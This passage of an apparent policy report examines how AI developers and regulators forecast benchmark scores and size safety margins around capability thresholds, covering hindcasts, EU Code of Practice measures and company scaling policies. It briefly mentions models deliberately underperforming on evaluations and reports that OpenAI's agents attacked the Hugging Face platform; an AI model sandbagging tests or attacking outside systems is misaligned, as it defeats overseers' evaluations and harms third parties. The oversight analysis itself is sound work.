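2. Group questions with similar success rates across the small models.
3. Fit a curve to each group, drop groups that show little growth or a poor prospect of reaching high accuracy, and extrapolate the rest.
4. Convert the forecast for the remaining questions into a forecast for the full benchmark.

The average error for the 70B model was 1.6 points, and the largest error, on GSM8K, was 2.7 points. The best of the four competing methods had an average error of 3.1 points and a largest error of 6.0.

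Before grouping the questions, the method removes those that all the small models failed on every attempt. These are the most relevant questions for a capability threshold, but Xu and colleagues state that they cannot estimate when a larger model will start to solve them. The predictable questions make up 94% of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 77% of the mathematics benchmark MATH and 53% of BIG-Bench Hard.

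The last step extends the forecast to the full benchmark, using a curve that relates scores on the predictable questions to scores on all questions. The curve is calibrated on existing models, and one suggested choice is Qwen2-72B, a finished model about as large as the target. A developer training the most capable model so far would have no comparable finished model to use. If the new model's added abilities lay mainly in the dropped questions, the curve would miss them.

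A simpler version that extrapolated every group had an average error of 2.2 points. Adding selection and conversion reduced this to 1.6 points but increased the error on three of the eight benchmarks. Xu and colleagues also compared alternative formulas by their errors on the same 70B model. On BIG-Bench Hard, the errors ranged from 0.5 points for the chosen formula to 11.7 for one of the rejected ones. If such comparisons influenced the final method, its error on that model understates the error to expect on the next model.

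Their second target is closer to a fresh test. It was a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, and they reused the question groups from the earlier models. The average error doubled to 3.1 points. That was still better than fitting a single curve directly to each benchmark, which gave an average error of 4.0 points. But the largest error was slightly worse with grouping, at 8.1 points compared with 7.9 for the single curve.

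Better proxies and careful grouping make benchmark scores easier to forecast. If difficult tasks are dropped, however, the forecast error covers only the tasks that remain. A developer can omit an unpredictable benchmark from a research paper, but a safety assessment has to include every benchmark its threshold depends on.

### How to run an honest hindcast

A hindcast is useful for deciding how large a safety margin should be only if the researcher could have made the same forecast without seeing the results of the larger runs. Four precautions help ensure this.

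The researcher first writes down the formula, the proxy, the fitting procedure and the rules for excluding runs or tasks, then applies them unchanged. This matters because, in the proxy table, choosing the proxy after the result is known reduces the apparent error by more than two thirds, with the same pilot runs and the same target.

A test of a forecasting method should hide all larger runs, including any results that might influence the choice of pilot runs. Gadre and colleagues searched 435 small models for good configurations, removed a group that performed better than the trend, and selected four to represent the rest. When they described this selection, they noted that the resulting curve also predicted their larger models closely, so those results were not hidden at that point. Finished models from other companies should also be hidden, unless the developer would have comparable ones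 when making the real forecast.

Exclusion rules can also depend on the target's result. *Hinted Scaling Laws* states that it excludes combinations of model family and benchmark on which every model scores zero, because predicting them would be trivial. But before the target run, a developer does not know whether the target will also score zero. The rule removes cases in which a method might have wrongly forecast an improvement, so the remaining errors cannot show how often the method makes that mistake.

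**Repeat at several cut-offs.** *Hinted Scaling Laws* does this by refitting its curve to the smallest models in a family, forecasting the larger ones, and then adding the next model to the fit. For a safety margin, each hindcast should also cover about the same distance as the real forecast. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has runs at every half power of ten from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and plans to extrapolate by a factor of 100. If each fit needs at least three levels of compute, the possible hindcasts are:

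| Runs used for the fit (FLOP) | Run to forecast (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^21 |
| 10^18 to 10^19.5 | 10^21.5 |
| 10^18 to 10^20 | 10^22 |

Nine levels of compute give only three hindcasts at the right distance, and those share most of their pilot runs. Shorter hindcasts are easier to collect but may miss errors that appear only at longer distances. Lourie and colleagues found that their small-scale laws for loss extrapolated well over a factor of ten. Further out, laws fitted to different samples of 128 runs diverged, because the forecasts depended more on the loss floor and the samples gave very different estimates of it.

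**Count correlated tasks as fewer cases.** Errors on different benchmarks from the same target run are correlated. If k tasks have errors with the same correlation ρ between every pair, their average is only as informative as this number of independent tasks:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between tasks were 0.5 (an invented figure), eight tasks would be equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and 100 tasks to just under 2. Adding more benchmarks can't raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

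A second target may add little evidence if it resembles the first. In the first two columns of the proxy table, the sizes of the errors for the 7B and 13B targets have a correlation of 0.97 across the eight tasks. The targets share an architecture and training data, and Bhagia and colleagues used the same pilot runs for both. The 16 errors are good evidence about which tasks are difficult for this method and this family of models, but for estimating how often a forecast fails, they are much closer to evidence from one target run than from 16.

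The researcher should then report every error with its sign. Most published averages don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, but the safety margin should be different if every forecast was 4 points too low than if half were too high.

### Publication bias

Even properly run hindcasts can give a misleading record if researchers publish only the successful ones. A team that proposes a forecasting method has a reason to show a target on which it works and no obligation to report the targets on which it failed. Selective reporting would make the published errors smaller than the errors a developer should expect.

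Selective publication can make a safety margin much too small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecast errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, but teams publish only the forecasts that missed by 5 points or less. The published errors then have a standard deviation of 2.7 points. A developer who assumed they were representative would set a one-sided 95% margin of 1.645 × 2.7, or 4.4 points. The true chance of exceeding that margin is 19%, almost four times the intended 5%.

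No one has measured how strong this bias is for scaling forecasts, and the studies above are not enough to estimate it. Single successes are common. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted its laws to runs between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, then trained one model with eight times the largest fitted compute. The model's loss and benchmark score both fell on the predicted curves. This result supports the paper's training method, but one success over a short extrapolation adds little to an estimate of how often forecasts miss.

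Some of the bias may run in the opposite direction. Researchers arguing against scaling laws have a reason to look for irregular tasks, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* describes its examples of changing trends as counterexamples. Its count of 18 out of 46 is less subject to this bias because another team had already assembled the list of tasks.

Recording forecasts in advance would solve much of the problem, but only if the developer also commits to publishing the outcome, since it could otherwise leave failed forecasts unreported. Within a company, a simpler remedy is to log every forecast, including those for cancelled or disappointing runs, and to use that log instead of published errors once it is long enough.

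### Forecasts from time trends

Some forecasts are based on dates instead of a set of pilot runs. Like the release-date forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues, they predict the capability of the best models available at a given date rather than the result of a particular run. Governments use them to prepare for new risks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. Its measure is like METR's 50% time horizon, but uses an 80% success rate. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* dates that estimate to November 2025. By February 2026, AISI had revised it to 4.7 months.

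This revision more than doubles the forecast for one year ahead. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. If task length doubles every eight months, that grows to 45 minutes after a year. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows to 94 minutes.

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Both the revision and the two later results showed models to be more capable than the earlier trend implied, which is the unsafe direction for a forecast to miss.

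AISI had checked how much its February estimate of the doubling time depended on individual models. Leaving out any one model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model determined the trend. This range is not a prediction interval, and it did not indicate how far the next two models would depart from the trend. AISI describes the fitted curve as an imperfect model of past results, not a prediction.

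The size of the departure is also uncertain. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, so the tests cannot show where either model would start to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what the models can do with a larger budget.

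The apparent break also depends on the test. Mythos Preview broke AISI's cyber trend but barely changed the trend for METR's software tasks, for which AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months without the model and 4.0 months with it.

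## What the EU Code of Practice and company frameworks say about margins

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists the past accuracy of similar assessments among the things a safety margin can reflect, which gives developers a reason to record their forecast errors. The Code sets no formula or minimum size for the margin.

Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, which published the final version in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models on the EU market. The chairs who led the drafting describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, in a statement included with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Providers that don't sign can show compliance in another way. The *Code of Practice*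 (2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### The margin in Measure 4.1

Under Measure 4.1, a provider that signs the Code (a signatory) has to define risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must:

- be defined in terms of model capabilities, although they may also include a model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable metrics;
- be measurable; and
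- include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

Each tier is in effect a capability threshold that the provider sets for itself. A signatory may use other criteria for a risk that tiers do not suit, except for the four risks that the Code specifies: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

The signatory then decides whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to be appropriate for the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

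- the sources of risk, for example if capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessments themselves, for example because of under-elicitation or the "historical accuracy of similar assessments"; and
- the safeguards, for example if users find ways around them.

A signatory must therefore allow for uncertainty in its assessments, but considering the accuracy of past forecasts is only an example of how to do so. A provider that widened its margin by a round number, without checking any earlier forecast, could argue that it had complied.

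The Measure also does not specify which assessments count as similar. A provider could count hindcasts within one model family, even though these leave out the effect of new training methods.

The Code applies its margin to the decision about whether a risk is acceptable, which depends on safeguards as well as capabilities, so the margin is broader than a distance in benchmark points. A provider whose model has passed a tier could still judge the risk acceptable if its safeguards were strong enough, and the margin would then have to cover the chance that those safeguards fail. Measure 3.4 allows qualitative risk estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical". A prediction interval can still inform these estimates because the tiers have to be measurable, but the provider has to explain how a score relates to a risk rating.

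Under Measure 4.2, signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. They must also act if it is reasonably foreseeable that the risks will soon become unacceptable. This makes forecasts relevant before a training run finishes, although the Code does not specify how long a period "soon" covers or how probable it must be that the risks will become unacceptable for this to count as foreseeable.

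Signatories report the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.2 requires the report to give a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. For a margin based on past errors, an obvious condition is a change in the training recipe or the elicitation method. The report must also describe how the provider decided to proceed.

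A provider can follow this structure without setting an adequate margin. In November 2025, METR published a sample framework that draws mainly on the Code and includes a section on risk tiers. METR says it does not believe the sample is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### Timelines and trigger points

Measure 1.1 requires signatories to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must justify it, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

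These timelines could become the record of advance forecasts that researchers mostly lack. Signatories have to give the AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks, and each update must include a version number, a date and a log of changes. If a provider gave a 90% range of dates for each tier, the AI Office could later count how many ranges contained the actual date.

A provider that made one forecast a year for each of the four specified risks would need five years to make the 19 forecasts required for a one-sided 95% conformal limit. Many of those forecasts would remain unresolved because the model had not reached the tier, and forecasts by one company would share many of the same errors. Because the forecasts give dates rather than scores, the provider would also need separate evidence to set a margin in benchmark points.

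Signatories may draw on aggregate forecasts, surveys and estimates produced with other providers. Pooling forecasts could build a track record sooner, but companies that rely on the same public trends would tend to err in the same direction.

Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests between full assessments, at trigger points that the provider can define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the tools available to the model. The provider has to justify these points, but the Code sets no maximum interval between tests. A longer interval needs a larger margin, since the model can improve further before the next test.

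### Thresholds in the AI Act

The provider's own tiers are separate from the EU AI Act's rules on which models carry systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into that category if it has high-impact capabilities, assessed with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model that it finds to have equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

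| Threshold | Who sets it | What it depends on | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | The AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | The provider has systemic-risk obligations unless it successfully contests the presumption |
| Designation under Annex XIII | The Commission, case by case | Several criteria, including compute and capabilities | The same obligations |
| Risk tier in the Code | The provider | Measurable capabilities, and other metrics if the provider chooses | Safeguards, or a decision not to proceed |

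A developer can estimate training compute accurately before a run begins, so the presumption needs hardly any allowance for forecast error. But compute is only a rough proxy for capability. The Code's chairs assumed that the systemic-risk obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but they warn that hundreds of models may exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They suggest that the Commission raise the threshold or explore capability-based alternatives.

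The criteria for designating a model under the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, and results on benchmarks and evaluations. The European Commission adds in its published answers on the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Pilot runs of base models usually leave out these features, so a developer could forecast a base model's score accurately and still misjudge whether the Commission would designate the finished model.

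None of these provisions sets a benchmark score as a threshold. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act says that benchmarks and capability indicators should supplement the compute threshold, but it doesn't name a test or a score. SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law, also identifies frontier models by training compute. No other law appears to use a benchmark score as a threshold.

### The Joint Research Centre's proposal

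The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, has published a detailed proposal for such a score. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines several benchmarks into one index and compares it with the index of a reference model. Outside experts wrote the study for the JRC, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

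They standardise the scores of more than 30 models and use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures most of the variation between models. With four benchmarks and scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the weights are:

| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

The index is the weighted sum of a model's four scores, minus 5.25.

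With GPT-4o as an example reference model, the threshold is 0.99. The enforcement authority would choose the actual reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds.

Providers would run the tests in stages to save money. A model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The next stage would have cut-offs of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5 (all three figures are illustrative). Only models that passed both stages would take the remaining tests, which could include subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering.

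The proposal does not add a safety margin to the threshold, so small errors in benchmark scores could change which side of it a model falls on. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 65% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 60% on MATH-level-5 and 80% on HumanEval would have an index of 0.88, below the threshold. If every score were two points higher, the index would be 1.08, above it. The suggested subset of SWE-bench Verified has only 50 problems, so a score of 50% would have a 95% sampling interval of about ±14 points.

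Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how the method responds to removing benchmarks or models from the data, and consider it robust enough for practical use. These tests support the choice of weights but do not measure how often the method would misclassify a model close to the threshold.

The proposed threshold for high-impact capabilities also differs from one for a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon, because it would rise as the field advances. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, thresholds and test procedures every six months. A model could therefore drop out of the category without becoming any less capable.

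They do not require the best possible scaffolding for agent tests, because they need to compare models, not find each model's maximum ability. A developer could not take that approach to a tier for dangerous capabilities, where weak elicitation would make a model look safer than it is. To address deliberate underperformance, they propose that the regulator's score would count if it were substantially better than the provider's and obtained using the provider's stated method.

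A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), argues that general capability is not enough, because a model with modest general scores might still help with a cyberattack, and a very capable model might not be especially dangerous. It therefore proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour. These tests would apply to models selected by an inexpensive first screen and to models intended for high-risk uses. But safety benchmarks are still immature, particularly for manipulation and loss of control, so they provide even less evidence for estimating forecast errors than general benchmarks do.

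### Guidance and enforcement since March 2026

The Signatory Taskforce, which brings together the AI Office and the companies that have signed the Code, discussed aggregate forecasts in March 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the July meeting covered monitoring after release and "marginal-risk" clauses. Under such a clause, a provider may consider advancing its model's capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. If a provider used one to go past its own limit, its usual safety margin would no longer constrain the decision.

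Later guidance covers how companies organise risk management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the Code's commitment on responsibilities, distinguishing between overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. These distinctions could help a company decide who sets a margin and who checks it, but not how large the margin should be. The AI Office has also published a workshop report on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators.

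On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office had also presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

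Martino Lena argues that access alone is not enough, because providers still partly define what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them. The size of a safety margin is one such choice. Measure 7.2 already requires signatories to explain it to the AI Office, but the Code requires them to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where necessary. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to compare companies' margins.

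### Buffers measured in effective compute

Some companies had adopted explicit buffers before the Code existed. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework both measured the gap between tests in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, a run of 10^24 FLOP that uses it counts as 2 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute.

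Both companies planned to test again after effective compute had grown by a set multiple. They also planned to test at a set time interval, because fine-tuning and tools can improve a model without further pretraining. They designed their tests to give a warning early enough that a model would not reach the dangerous level between tests.

Suppose a developer tests after every fivefold increase in effective compute and sets the warning at a level that models reach with one-eighth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. The effective compute of a model that only just avoids the warning could grow fivefold before the next test. That leaves a factor of 8/5, or 1.6, to cover all other errors. This is smaller than the forecast's standard deviation in the earlier example of a steep rise in accuracy, which was a factor of two in compute.

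Effective compute is an estimate, and inferring it from a model's loss can magnify small errors. The effect of the same multiple can also vary widely between benchmarks and between points on one benchmark's curve. On the steep curve in that example, roughly tripling the compute raised accuracy from 12% to 50%, while the same increase far below the transition raised it by less than two percentage points. A buffer set as a fixed multiple of compute therefore does not provide a fixed margin in capability.

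Later frameworks relied less on fixed buffers. The second version of Anthropic's framework, from October 2024, still used growth in effective compute to decide when a model needed a full assessment. It also asked staff to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision described early-warning tests with an alert threshold, intended to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

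Anthropic rewrote its policy again in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version also dropped the commitment to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Any margin therefore has less practical effect, since exceeding it need not stop development.

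No company appears to have published a buffer derived from measured forecast errors. Companies based their early buffers on the planned interval between tests and a judgement about how much could change in that time. This is a reasonable way to plan a testing schedule, but it does not provide a probability that a model will stay below the threshold.

### Treating a threshold as reached when it cannot be ruled out

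Some developers now apply safeguards before they have shown that a model needs them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections. It had not determined that the model had passed the threshold for requiring them, but it could no longer rule that out.

A more recent example is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a Critical level for cybersecurity, above High. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level and said that only a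 small group of testers would have access to its full cyber capabilities.

The precaution proved justified, because OpenAI confirmed the level 25 days after it put stronger controls in place. But we can't tell from one case how often the rule would restrict a model that later turned out to be below the threshold. OpenAI was also tightening its controls in August after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so the threshold may not have been its only reason for caution.

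A "cannot rule out" rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also gives the developer an incentive to improve its tests, because poor tests make it harder to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, whereas a fixed buffer stays the same size however poor the tests are.

The rule still needs a standard of evidence. In the earlier example of five training runs, the 95% prediction limit was 64.7 and the 95% tolerance limit was 68.4. With a threshold of 65, only the prediction limit would rule out a crossing. A developer that doesn't specify the type of limit and the probability in advance can reach either conclusion from the same data.

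The rule is also harder to apply before a training run. When all the pilot runs score at the floor, their results may be compatible with almost any score for the target run. A developer applying the rule strictly would then have to treat every large run as a possible crossing. A more practical version would require safeguards during training and let the developer lift them only if tests of the actual model supported it. That could be expensive, but it would reduce the developer's reliance on the forecast.

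### Do buffers assume what they are meant to replace?

Barnett and Thiergart object that a buffer depends on a forecasting ability that AI evaluations lack. A developer can't know whether its buffer is large enough unless it can predict how much more capable a model could become before the next test. If capabilities can jump suddenly, a long series of gradual improvements doesn't guarantee that the next one will be gradual.

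AISI first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months. If a developer tests every six months, task length grows between tests by a factor of 1.7 at the first rate and 2.4 at the second. A twofold buffer that looked adequate under the first estimate would therefore be too small under the second. Two later models substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

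However, a developer can set a useful margin with an inaccurate forecast if it has a reliable upper limit on how much the forecast will underestimate capability. Even a poor forecasting method can provide that limit if it has a long, representative record. The objection is strongest when no such record exists, for example for an ability that no pilot model shows or a training method with no precedent. A larger buffer may help in those cases, but no one can calculate how much protection it gives.

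Developers have reasons to prefer judgement to fixed numbers. Anthropic presented its October 2024 policy as a more flexible approach. Benchmarks reach their ceilings, faulty questions distort scores, and a compute multiple can miss the effect of a new scaffold. A fixed rule may also force a decision that other evidence clearly contradicts. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol shows the value of judgement because it did not depend on a usable time-horizon estimate.

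These arguments are better reasons to revise numbers often than to have none. Hobbhahn and colleagues also want regulators to be able to replace outdated tests, but they propose explicit thresholds with a review every six months. A developer could likewise state its safety margin as a number, give the evidence for it, and record its reasons whenever it departs from that number. Without a stated number, no one can later check how often the margin was large enough.

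## Sizing a margin from measured forecast error

A developer that wants to state its safety margin as a number can take it from its own record of past misses. The rule is to proceed with the target run only if:

forecast + margin < capability threshold

The margin is a high quantile of past forecast errors, such as the 95th percentile. If future errors resemble past ones, about one in 20 will exceed a 95th-percentile margin.

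This rule is built from standard statistics, and no regulator or AI company appears to use it. The closest published text is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the EU Code. Its margins allow for under-elicitation, "perhaps based on historical precedent", but it gives no formula. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the upper end of a confidence interval with the threshold, and collecting a larger sample if the interval overlaps the threshold. That interval is for the average help an existing model gives its users, so it would be too narrow for the score of one new model.

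Nuclear engineering is a closer precedent. Since 1989, US regulators have let operators combine a realistic simulation of an accident with an explicit allowance for uncertainty, instead of making every assumption pessimistic. *Statistical Foundation for Decision Making in Nuclear Safety–Related Problems* (Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2014) describes how engineers use a tolerance interval as the test statistic for safety decisions. But an AI developer can't repeat a large training run dozens of times with different inputs, as engineers can with a simulation.

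### One record, different margins

In this invented example, a developer has ten hindcasts with errors (actual minus forecast) of −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 points. The forecast for the next model is 40, and the capability threshold is 50. The errors have a standard deviation of 3.375 points and a mean of 1.5, so the forecasts have tended to be slightly too low.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the one-sided 95% prediction margin is:

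1.5 + 1.833 × 3.375 × √(1 + 1/10) = 8.0

The margin that covers 95% of future errors with 95% confidence, often called a 95/95 margin, is:

1.5 + 2.911 × 3.375 = 11.3

The conformal rank rule does not assume that errors are normally distributed. With the ten errors here, it sets the 90% limit at the largest error and gives no finite limit at 95%.

| Method | Margin (points) | Forecast plus margin | Decision |
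|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 90% | 8 | 48 | Proceed |
| Normal prediction, 95% | 8.0 | 48.0 | Proceed |
| Normal tolerance, 95/95 | 11.3 | 51.3 | Hold |
| Conformal, 95% | None | None | Hold |

The decision depends on whether the developer wants a guarantee for one run or for many. If forecast errors are normally distributed, the next error has about a 2% chance of exceeding the 10-point gap, so a single run passes at the 5% level. The tolerance margin is better for a company that will reuse the same margin for many runs.

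Ten errors are too few to show whether the normal distribution is a reasonable assumption. These errors lean towards the unsafe, positive side, ranging from −3 to 8. If large positive errors are more common than the normal distribution implies, both margins based on it are too small.

More cases would narrow the tolerance margin considerably. The next table keeps the same mean and standard deviation and changes only the number of cases. The tolerance factors for three, five and six cases come from the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1*, and the others come from the standard formula.

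| Independent errors | 95% prediction margin | 95/95 tolerance margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.9 | 27.3 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| 60 | 7.2 | 8.3 |

With 17 such errors instead of ten, the 95/95 margin would drop just below 10 points and the run would pass, so a developer close to the threshold gains a lot from seven more hindcasts.

### Why a distribution-free margin needs 59 cases

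A developer that doesn't want to assume a normal distribution can use the largest past error as a 95/95 margin, but only with enough cases. This margin is too small if all n errors happen to fall below the true 95th percentile. Each independent error does so with probability 0.95, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95^n. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

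The developer needs 59 cases to be 95% confident that the largest error among them covers at least 95% of future errors. With ten cases, the developer can be only 40% confident of that. At 95% confidence, the largest of ten errors covers at least 74% of future errors.

By the same formula, a margin that covers 90% of future errors with 95% confidence requires 29 cases, and one that covers 99% requires 299. *ThinkJev* (2026) uses the formula to decide when a fast component of an AI system may answer on its own, and counts related decisions, such as variants of one template, as a single case. A developer should likewise count benchmarks from one target run as a single case.

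The nuclear industry commonly uses the 59-case rule. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) found that the rule can quantify uncertainty effectively but tends to overestimate the 95th percentile substantially. For normally distributed errors, the largest of 59 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, while the true 95th percentile is 1.6 above it. A developer who uses the rule doesn't have to assume that errors are normally distributed, but gets a wider margin.

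Another weakness, which Pal and Makai (2004) point out in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, is that an analyst who repeats the procedure has a non-negligible chance of getting a higher limit. With two independent sets of 59 errors, the second set has the larger maximum half the time, so an analyst who is allowed to choose between sets can lower the margin without forecasting any better.

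They propose a sign test instead. To apply it to forecasts, the developer would fix the margin in advance and count how many past errors exceed it. A 95/95 claim requires 59 cases with no exceedance, 93 with one, or 124 with two. The test suits a decision about a particular run because the gap between forecast and threshold is already known, and one bad forecast no longer sets the margin by itself.

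### Points, log-odds or compute

An error of 8 points corresponds to a larger difference in compute at low scores than at scores near 50%. On the logistic curve used earlier, with a slope of 4 per tenfold increase in compute, moving from 2% to 10% takes about 2.7 times the compute, while moving from 40% to 48% takes only 1.2 times, because the curve is steeper there.

The table compares a fixed margin of 8 points with a fixed margin of 1 in log-odds.

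| Forecast | Upper limit with 8 points | Compute factor equal to 8 points | Upper limit with 1 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 2.7 | 5% |
| 12% | 20% | 1.4 | 27% |
| 40% | 48% | 1.2 | 64% |
| 80% | 88% | 1.4 | 92% |
| 95% | 103% (impossible) | None | 98% |

On this curve, log-odds rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a margin of 1 in log-odds always corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. On a real benchmark the slope may change, and the same log-odds margin would then correspond to a different factor.

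The choice of unit can reverse the decision in the ten-error example. If the 8-point error came from a hindcast that forecast 2% for a model that scored 10%, the error is 1.7 in log-odds. Adding that to a forecast of 40% gives 78%, far above the threshold. If the hindcast instead forecast 40% for a model that scored 48%, the error is only 0.3 in log-odds, and a margin of 8 points is appropriate for the new forecast. A developer that recorded only the 8-point difference could not tell which case applies.

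The choice of unit also changes how past errors rank, which matters for the conformal rule. Suppose one model scored 6% against a forecast of 2%, and another scored 48% against a forecast of 40%. The first model's error is smaller in percentage points (4 versus 8) but more than three times as large in log-odds.

The best unit is the one in which past errors have about the same spread whatever the forecast. The developer can check this by comparing errors from low-scoring and high-scoring hindcasts. Points work well when all the hindcasts are close to the threshold score. Log-odds are usually better when the hindcasts cover a wide range of scores, but they are infinite at 0% and 100%. A common correction is to add half a success and half a failure to each result. Before converting multiple-choice scores to log-odds, the developer also has to remove the score expected from guessing. For forecasts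 of loss, *Practical Scaling Laws* records errors as differences in the logarithm of the loss, so each error is measured relative to the loss.

Compute is the most convenient unit for planning because the developer controls it. But converting a score into compute requires the slope of the curve, which can't be estimated from pilot runs that score at the floor. If a threshold is defined by task length, the margin can be measured in task length too. METR's template defines an example cyber threshold as solving, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A model with a forecast of three hours would be below that threshold by a factor of 2.7, or 1.4 doublings. At one doubling every 4.7 months, this is a lead of less than seven months.

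Whatever the unit, the developer should keep every forecast with its outcome, not just the margin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects developers to revise capability thresholds as AI and the defences around it change. When a threshold changes, the developer can use the saved forecasts and outcomes to recalculate the margin near the new one.

### Choosing the error level from costs

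The 95% level is a convention. A developer can derive a level from the costs of the two possible mistakes. A miss is a run that goes ahead and crosses the threshold unnoticed. A false alarm is a run that the developer holds back although it would have stayed below. If p is the chance of crossing, the expected costs are:

- p × (cost of a miss) if the developer proceeds; and
- (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm) if it holds.

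Proceeding is cheaper when p is smaller than the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. The margin should therefore be the quantile:

cost of a miss / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the quantile is 19/20, or 95%. If it is 99 times as bad, the quantile is 99%. If the two are equally bad, the quantile is 50%, and the margin only corrects for the typical bias in past forecasts.

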